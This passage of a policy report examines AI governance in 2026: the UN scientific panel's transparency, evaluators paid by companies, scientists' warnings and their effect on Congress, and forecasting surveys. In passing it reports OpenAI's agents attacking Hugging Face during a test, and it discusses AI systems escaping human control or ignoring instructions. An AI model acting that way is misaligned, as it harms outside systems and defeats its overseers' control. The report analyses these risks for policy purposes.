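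Other evidence supports a more general worry about the panel's transparency. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues found in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (July 2026) that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed how much each gave, any conditions on the funding, or its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Their article came out before the Byline Times investigation and does not confirm its claims.

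To manage conflicts of interest on the panel, the UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. Kahl says the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed safeguards where necessary, including having members stand aside from some work. These rules may work well, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the declarations.

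Some conflicts of interest are visible anyway. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. They bring knowledge that few academics have, and they are too few to outvote the other 36. A member with ties to a company's funder has a weaker conflict than one the company employs, and neither tie proves that the member changed a finding. The brief on Hugging Face, for example, does not appear to favour OpenAI.

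Members' interests might affect which topics the panel chooses. Tucker and colleagues ask why its first report gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They observe that these priorities match the research of some prominent members. The match could be innocent, since governments created the panel partly to study new dangers, and scientists naturally emphasise the problems they think most serious. The panel could answer the question by publishing how it chose its topics.

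The report also warned that many safety assessments come from the companies that built the systems, but it relied heavily on companies' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do. A panel without access to the models can hardly avoid this, but it could say which results an outsider had checked and which came only from the developer.

International scientific bodies handle members' interests in several ways:

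- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues favour publishing every member's declaration and having a committee that can make members stand aside. Publishing declarations would take little effort and would let readers judge the Byline Times claims. Virginia Dignum, a co-author, served on the UN body that proposed the panel, so these criticisms do not come from opponents of the idea.

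### The EU's independent experts

The EU's panel draws its experts from a narrower range of countries than the UN's, but its advice can have legal consequences. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission selects the experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If they conclude that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a formal warning, called a qualified alert, without a vote by national governments.

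The Commission can then demand information from the developer, evaluate the model, require changes and fine the developer if it fails to comply. The experts cannot force the Commission to use these powers, and it might prefer to wait if it wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington. The instructions CAISI received in 2025 to resist foreign regulation suggest that such a dispute is quite possible.

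Still, a company has more reason to answer this panel's questions than the UN panel's, because the Commission can compel an answer. The experts can ask the Commission to obtain information they need for their work. Because they have to go through officials, they depend on the Commission for access as well as for their appointments.

### Evaluators that companies pay

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could see far more than any public panel. By working alongside staff, they may learn how a company trained a model, which tests it failed and what the company plans to release next, while a government tester who gets a model a few weeks before its launch may learn none of this.

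But the company pays the evaluators and can end their access. The Associated Press reports that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can choose to do without their evaluations. Anthropic also has the right to approve its new evaluators' reports, which limits the evaluators further. The auditors promised in the White House Accord may have a similar problem.

Suppose an evaluation firm earns half its income from one AI company and finds a serious fault in a model a week before its planned release. If the firm insists on publishing the finding, it may lose the contract and have to dismiss staff. The company does not need to threaten anyone, because the firm's managers can see this risk. They might sincerely persuade each other that the fault is less serious than they first thought.

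Companies could reduce this pressure by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else choose the evaluators. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding for the UN panel for a similar reason, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular result. Contracts could also run for a fixed term, and a company that ended one early could be required to explain why in public. Dropping an evaluator over unwelcome findings would then draw attention to those findings.

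Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asks what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that public testers could repeat a sample of the private evaluators' tests. To do this for every leading company, CAISSI would need more than $10 million a year and would have to start publishing again.

Anthropic could make its own promise more convincing without waiting for the government. It could give up the right to approve evaluators' reports and keep only the right to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Someone outside the company could settle disputes about what falls into those categories.

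## Do scientists' public warnings and refusals change policy?

Scientists who can't see unreleased models or get onto official panels can still warn the public, and the people who build AI can refuse to build it. A warning can put a subject on the agenda, change an official decision such as a law, or lead developers to change their practices without a law. Putting a subject on the agenda is by far the easiest of these, and campaigners sometimes mistake it for a change in policy.

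### The letters of 2023 and 2025

Three statements drew worldwide attention before 2026:

| Statement | Demand | Some well-known signers | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | None ordered a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei | Britain held an AI safety summit that November |
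| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon | Two American legislators proposed a ban 11 months later |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, organised the first and third. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter, but no leading company announced a pause, and Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. The letter's lesser requests for outside audits and ways to label AI-generated content had more success, as President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with safety testing and labelling. Officials might have done this without the letter, since ChatGPT had already got their attention.

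The extinction statement was a single sentence that proposed no policy, so company heads could sign it without promising to change anything. It probably helped make extinction a respectable subject for ministers. But Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind six days before it appeared, so we can't credit the summit to the statement alone.

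The 2025 statement made the most drastic demand but had no visible effect on the administration. Less than two months later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban in September 2026, which goes further than the statement did.

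### July to October 2026

The warnings of 2026 came much closer together, and mostly from inside the companies:

| Date | Warnings and incidents | Officials' actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | | Two House members publish a draft AI bill |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' attack on Hugging Face | |
| 23 July | | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 company employees publish a joint letter | |
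| 3 September | | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay on pacing | |
| 14 September | | Trump calls the danger a "hoax" |
| 16 September | Hinton briefs members of Congress | A senator blocks a "kill switch" bill |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord |
| 4 October | | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |

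The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), argued that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi thinks this let people sign even if they doubted the time had come to act.

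The letter was hardly a revolt against company leaders, since its signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it, according to Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Coxon was more critical of his employer. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that his post had more than 125 million views and that he left Anthropic after four months, before he could keep any of his shares. Leaving without the shares makes it harder to say he was promoting the company. But he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise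 safety to beat a rival, so he was warning about where competition would lead and did not claim to expose wrongdoing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Four days later Amodei called for slower development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him.

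Academics were most visible at the briefing on 16 September. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely. He appeared with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Hinton called the attack a "little Chernobyl". Asked after the briefing how long Congress had to set limits, he said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

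Also in September, 22 researchers from universities and companies published a paper on the automation of AI research. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported their tentative estimate that AI might complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. No official is known to have acted on it.

### What the order of events can show

Some of the warnings and refusals came too late to have caused the political action around them. House members introduced two of the main bills five days before the employees' letter and eight weeks before Hinton's briefing. Sanders and Casar announced their ban before Coxon resigned. Sanders had also arranged the briefing before Amodei's essay appeared; Curi (2026) reported the plan in *Scoop* on 9 September.

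Congress had begun work on AI legislation before the Hugging Face attack. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a 269-page draft on 4 June, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of it. But the attack probably explains why so many legislators became interested. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the sponsors of another bill cited the attack as their reason. Senate leaders reopened talks on older proposals. This fits Haas's account of how officials respond to a shock.

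The scientists' earlier warnings may have affected how officials understood the attack. Without those warnings, Congress might have treated it as an ordinary break-in and asked only for better cybersecurity. Several legislators instead talked about keeping humans in control of AI, as Hinton and others had for years. This influence is plausible, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

The order of events is less useful for explaining the White House Accord, because several possible causes came shortly before it: Amodei's essay, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and an approaching election in which AI was unpopular. In a September poll reported in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Trump's plans may also have preceded the signing. The aggregator Drudge Retort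 carried the headline *Trump Vows to Form 'AI Force'* (2026) on 20 September, nine days before the Accord and two weeks before the formal announcement.

Company heads still probably had the most influence on the Accord, because it needed their signatures. Its outside audits also resemble the outside evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised that month. Trump did not need Hinton's agreement, and there is no sign that he sought it.

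By Dür's test, the employees' letter achieved little with the administration. The signers wanted official support for tools to pace AI research around the world, but they got a voluntary agreement among American companies and a task force to keep America ahead. The incident channel with China is closer to what they wanted, but the two governments had agreed to resume talks in May, before the letter.

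### The president says no

Trump responded to the warnings by calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX", comparing it to the investigation of his ties to Russia and to his impeachments. According to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, he also called the push for regulation "treasonous" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong and smart president. The Greek site Newsit reported that in the same period he claimed the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was pleased about the campaign against AI.

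House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a milder version, saying the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. That is a fair objection to the most confident predictions, but Coxon had said that people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and a small chance of that would still matter. After Hinton's briefing, Republican Senator John Kennedy said that even a 1 per cent chance deserved to be taken seriously, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026).

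Trump also asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He seems to have meant that their calls for regulation were suspect, and critics of the companies sometimes agree, because rules can protect large firms from small competitors. That suspicion is harder to apply to Hinton, who had resigned from Google, or to Coxon.

### Congress and the election

Sanders had invited both parties to the briefing, but Kennedy was the only Republican there. The same day, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his own bill requiring an emergency off switch in advanced AI models. He had clearly written it before he heard Hinton. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul offered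 a committee to study the subject, but Kennedy refused because he thought it would only cause delay.

In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

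The warnings did reach some candidates' programmes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. William Lawrence, a new House member from the same state, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

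The best evidence that warnings are shaping policy is the revision of the FRONTIER Act. The bill already provided for independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November, Trahan was rewriting it to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, the main danger described in the employees' letter. Hinton and Amodei had also raised that danger, so nobody can say whose warning influenced the bill.

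Legislators still need experts after they have accepted a warning. The AI Kill Switch Act covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not apply to the Hugging Face attack, which inspired it, because that attack began inside a test of an unreleased model. A specialist who read the draft could have noticed this, but few open letters offer that kind of help.

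Congress had passed none of these bills by 4 December. Democrats take control in January, but they disagree about which ideas to combine and whether federal rules should override state ones, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.

### What the states did

US states have acted sooner. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier model safety, and Democrats won control of six more state governments in November.

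Academics tried to influence California's AI legislation both through public advocacy and by advising the governor. In 2024 Hinton and Bengio publicly supported a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety measures for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then asked a small group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, to advise on an alternative. Their 2025 report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Newsom signed a narrower law along those lines that September.

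The academics Newsom invited to advise him had a more visible effect than the famous academics who campaigned. But Li had opposed the stricter bill, so Newsom may have picked advisers he expected to agree with.

### Project Maven

Refusing to work puts more pressure on an employer than signing a letter does. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The first contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, though leaked emails suggested that Google expected much more. Employees learned of the project in early 2018, and about 4,000 of them, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter supporting the employees.

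On 1 June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with those principles.

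The Pentagon found other suppliers for Project Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company that had long worked for the security services, took over much of the software, and companies including Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft did related work. In 2024 Palantir won a $480 million contract for Maven, and the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion the next year.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. That December its Gemini model was the first available on GenAI.mil, the military platform that Anthropic was negotiating over at the time.

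By Dür's test, the employees had considerable influence over Google, which did what they asked and kept its promise for more than six years. They did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and wanted to regain engineers' trust, so the employees may have affected how officials presented the work.

### When does withdrawal have force?

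One resignation rarely stops a project. David Parnas left the missile defence panel in 1985 and helped to change the public argument, but the programme continued. Anthropic lost one researcher when Coxon left. The 1,171 people then listed on the employees' letter would have been very hard to replace if they had stopped work together, but the letter did not threaten this.

A collective threat to quit can be powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board took Altman back within five days. The employees had scarce skills, acted together and had other jobs available. They were defending Altman and probably the value of their shares, so it may be harder to unite people behind a refusal that would cost them money.

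Workers' leverage also changes with the job market. Google was competing hard for engineers in 2018, but it cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees who protested a contract with the Israeli government.

Academics have less leverage when they withhold their work because companies employ their own researchers, but academics can put pressure on another university. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries said they would boycott KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a laboratory it had opened with an arms manufacturer. Within days KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. The threat mattered because KAIST needed visitors and joint projects. But KAIST also said it had never intended to build such weapons, and if that was true, it gave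 up little by making the promise.

Workers would find it harder to stop a government than a single employer because a government needs only one capable supplier. They would have to persuade nearly every company that could provide the technology to refuse, including foreign companies if the government is willing to buy abroad.

### Do warnings backfire?

Some critics think warnings make matters worse. If scientists tell a president that AI could overpower humanity, he may conclude that whoever controls it could overpower every rival. He might then spend more on it and keep it secret.

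There is some evidence that warnings about AI have encouraged developers to build it. Sam Altman said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had got many people interested in building human-level AI and had helped DeepMind find funding. Fear of what Google might do with the technology also partly motivated OpenAI's founders.

The evidence about governments is weaker. Trump adopted the critics' word when he renamed AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and he says it is bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He seems to accept their claim that AI is powerful but reject their claim that it is dangerous. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership as a matter of national security lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

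Trump wanted to lead in AI before the open letters of 2025 and 2026. In the first days of his second term he announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment plan, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. China published its national plan in 2017, after AlphaGo's victories, and Congress created its security commission the following year, both before the open letters of 2023. Governments can see what AI does and how much companies spend on it, so they would probably have wanted it even if every scientist had kept quiet.

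Scientists' silence about the dangers would also have a downside, because officials would then hear about AI's power mainly from companies that want to sell it to them.

Whether a warning backfires probably depends on the kind of warning. Scientists who say that nobody can control a system give a government a reason to be careful with its own, while those who say that a rival may build it first give the government a reason to hurry, as Einstein's 1939 letter was meant to do. Many AI companies make both arguments. Coxon objected to the second, warning that people were using excessive fear of competitors and China to justify moving faster.

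## Do academic experts give better guidance than officials and companies?

Academic experts are freer than officials or company leaders to say unwelcome things about AI, but there is little evidence that they predict its progress any better, and nobody elected them. The three groups have rather different strengths:

| | Academics | Officials | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the technology | Good on methods and released models, weak on unreleased ones | Good on threats and military needs, often weak on AI | Best on their own systems and plans |
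| Accuracy of forecasts | Have often underestimated test results | Little public record to check | Expect faster progress than most experts, with some bold failures |
| Conflicts of interest | Grants, company funding, reputation | Budgets, careers, past decisions | Sales, share prices, regulation |
| Accountability to the public | Weak, mostly to other scientists | Strongest, through elections, Congress and the courts | Weak, mostly to investors and customers |

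Tenured professors can criticise a minister or a company without losing their jobs, but voters cannot remove them if their advice turns out badly. Company leaders know the most about upcoming models, but they may profit from what they recommend, as may most members of Trump's science council. Officials may be slow to admit that a programme they approved has failed. Some academics also take company money, the UN panel faces complaints about conflicts of interest, and researchers who have built careers on AI's dangers, or on dismissing them, have reputations to protect.

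### Who predicts AI progress best?

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has regularly collected forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute compares these with forecasts from the public and from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. At launch, 41 of the panel's 76 computer scientists were professors. Because the "experts" also include company staff and economists, readers cannot tell from the published medians whether academics forecast better than the other experts.

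In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That meant solving five of only 15 problems, so one or two more or fewer would have changed the score a lot. But the Institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

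The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. The panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Expertise made little difference to this forecast, but more to predictions of when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, which the experts expected by 2030, the superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037.

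Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were right or fairly close on four tests. They were 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking skills, and that error mattered because a year of AI cyber attacks followed. An older review published by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, found that people had underestimated progress on tests but overestimated it on other measures, including some economic ones. A professor who underestimates AI's next test score may therefore still be right to doubt that AI will soon transform the economy.

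Company leaders generally expect much faster progress than the experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Recent test results have moved closer to the leaders' expectations, but the leaders have a mixed record of prediction. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year, but a year later there were none. Academics make such mistakes too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would probably outperform them within five years, and hospitals are still training them.

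The exact question a panel answered also matters. The Institute first reported a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but its panellists had predicted what share of the panel would describe progress as rapid. The Institute corrected its wording after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

### What national security professionals expect

Officials rarely publish forecasts that anyone can check, but a survey gives some idea of what people close to them think. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The researchers sent 350 invitations to people they found through professional networks and participants' suggestions. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten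 years. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, closing six days before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The main results were:

- 72 per cent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to national security, and 51 per cent ranked automated disinformation there.
- The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.
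- 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.
- 96 per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, 56 per cent would ban lethal autonomy without human authorisation, and 52 per cent would rule out AI for mass surveillance.

The bans on lethal autonomy and mass surveillance resemble the two restrictions Anthropic refused to drop. Many security professionals apparently share the company's worries, though they may not think a company should be the one to impose the limits.

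The sample probably includes too many people who already worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. The survey's foreword says that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. But only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept, so the majority was about 34 people, less than a third of the sample.

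Self-selection can greatly change survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median chance of about 50 per cent that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent.

The best comparison is with a survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey covered 1,580 people who had published at leading venues in 2023. Only about 10 per cent of those invited responded, and researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026.

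| Question | Security professionals, 2026 | AI researchers, 2024 | Differences in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will very advanced AI arrive? | 2032 (median) | 2042 (median) | The researchers' definition also required AI to be cheaper than people at every task |
| How likely is the worst outcome? | Most said below 1 per cent | 10 per cent (median) | Professionals considered extinction within 50 years; researchers also counted lasting loss of human power |
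| How fast should AI develop? | 29 per cent leaned towards speed, 32 per cent towards safety, 38 per cent wanted a balance | 34 per cent preferred a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one, 29 per cent the current one | Professionals weighed speed against safety; researchers chose the pace that made them most optimistic |

The professionals expected advanced AI sooner, but they also answered more than a year later. Their estimates are hard to reconcile, since they put the chance of losing control at 33 per cent but the chance of extinction very low. Many probably had limited failures in mind, such as an agent that ignores its instructions until somebody stops it. The two groups look surprisingly similar on the pace of development, so they don't divide neatly into alarmed scientists and complacent security officials.

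### Does expertise give a right to decide?

Even if academics made the best forecasts, this would not entitle them to decide how much danger a country should accept in return for better medicine or a stronger army. Technical knowledge does not settle that question, and the security professionals disagreed about it: 35 per cent put the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe below 1 per cent, 26 per cent put it at 5 per cent or more, and 24 per cent were too uncertain to name a figure.

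Experts also have different expectations of AI from the people who would live with the results. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. A government that simply followed the experts' wishes might impose risks that most citizens would refuse.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke suggests how experts can help without taking over the decision. He describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings without considering their use, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one policy, while an honest broker sets out a range of policies and what each would probably do. If Congress asked about AI systems that design their successors, an issue advocate might call for a ban.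 An honest broker would compare a ban with licensing, audits and no new rules, even if she disliked some of those options.

Pielke accepts that scientists may be advocates, but objects when they present a political preference as if the science required it. By this standard, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was legitimate because its signers openly asked for a policy. A scientist who said that test results "prove" the need for a ban would be hiding a judgement about acceptable risk.

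Facts and values are harder to separate in practice. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, examined the scientists who advised American regulators on matters such as chemicals and drugs. She found that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, because the evidence is incomplete and someone must decide how much is enough. AI testers face the same problem when a model gives useful help with, say, three of the ten steps in making a pathogen and they must decide whether to call it dangerous. A strict threshold will delay some harmless models and a loose one may let a dangerous model through, so even a technical committee is partly making policy when it sets the threshold.

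Officials have a right to set the goals, but they cannot choose well if all their facts come from people with something to sell. Suppose a defence minister wants to reduce civilian deaths and a company says its AI can tell soldiers from civilians. If nobody outside the company has tested the system, the minister may buy it and find that it increases civilian deaths.

Many of the security professionals recognised this danger. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report wide agreement that the government lacks in-house expertise and depends on suppliers it cannot check. One respondent warned that companies could shape policy "in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". These concerns are a strong reason to pay for independent evidence. Government laboratories could do some of the testing, but academics can usually publish their results and do not depend on one customer.

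### The security case for official control

Officials know things that academics do not. The advisers of 1949 could not learn from physics what the Soviet Union intended, and a professor today cannot learn from computer science what the Chinese army plans to do with AI. Officials also have to answer for the country's defence. If a professor persuades the government not to build a weapon and a rival then uses one, voters will blame the government.

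Speed also matters. AI-assisted cyber attacks can unfold in minutes, while an advisory committee may take months to report. In the security survey, 59 per cent of respondents named speed of response as one of the most significant gaps in America's defences against AI threats.

These are good reasons to let officials handle emergencies and keep some information secret, but weaker reasons to exclude outsiders from slower decisions, such as whether to buy autonomous weapons. Hurrying can also be dangerous. The professionals' top concern about military AI was that it would make decisions too fast for humans to control.

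A closed group can also make serious mistakes if its members don't challenge each other. The psychologist Irving Janis compared two secret decisions by President Kennedy in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In 1961 Kennedy's advisers mostly didn't voice their doubts about the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which failed within three days. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, many of the same people met in secret again, but Kennedy encouraged them to argue and sometimes stayed away so that they would speak freely. Advisers can therefore still disagree in secret meetings, but whether they do depends heavily on the leader.

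Even when insiders object, secrecy makes it easier to ignore them. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA said that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were for ordinary rockets, and later investigations supported the specialists. Senior officials cited the tubes in public while most of the specialists' reasoning stayed secret.

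A similar gap seems to exist over AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Only 29 per cent of the professionals Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed leaned towards speed. The sample may be unusually cautious, but the defence secretary should at least hear from people like them before he assumes that his department agrees.

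### When academics disagree

Academics cannot give officials a single answer on catastrophic risk because they disagree about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They think people can keep control through ordinary measures such as audits and monitoring, and that restricting powerful models to a few companies could concentrate power. Yann LeCun of New York University, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considers fears of an AI takeover misguided. LeCun also has commercial interests, having worked for Meta and founded an AI company.

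The Hugging Face attack did not settle the argument. Hinton saw it as an early warning of lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters could point to the UN panel's finding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, a lapse that ordinary measures might have fixed.

Academics and company scientists also differ on how AI will develop. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would cause explosive growth. Company researchers may have seen stronger evidence in unreleased models, or they may have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, and we can't tell from the interviews which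 explanation is right.

Estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI vary even among people who take the risk seriously. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites figures ranging from more than 10 per cent within a decade to 70 per cent within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. Hinton called a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These numbers reflect how worried people are, and officials should not treat them like accident statistics.

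Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But a loss of more than $100 billion qualified as a catastrophe, which is far less severe than extinction. Experts can also be both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 researcher survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 per cent of these optimists saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

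With so much disagreement, officials can easily choose experts who suit them. A minister could fill a ten-person panel with well-qualified researchers who all want AI to develop faster, or who all want it to slow down. The minister can also choose which survey question to cite. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave 2042 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. A minister could use the earlier date to argue for hurrying or the later one to argue for waiting.

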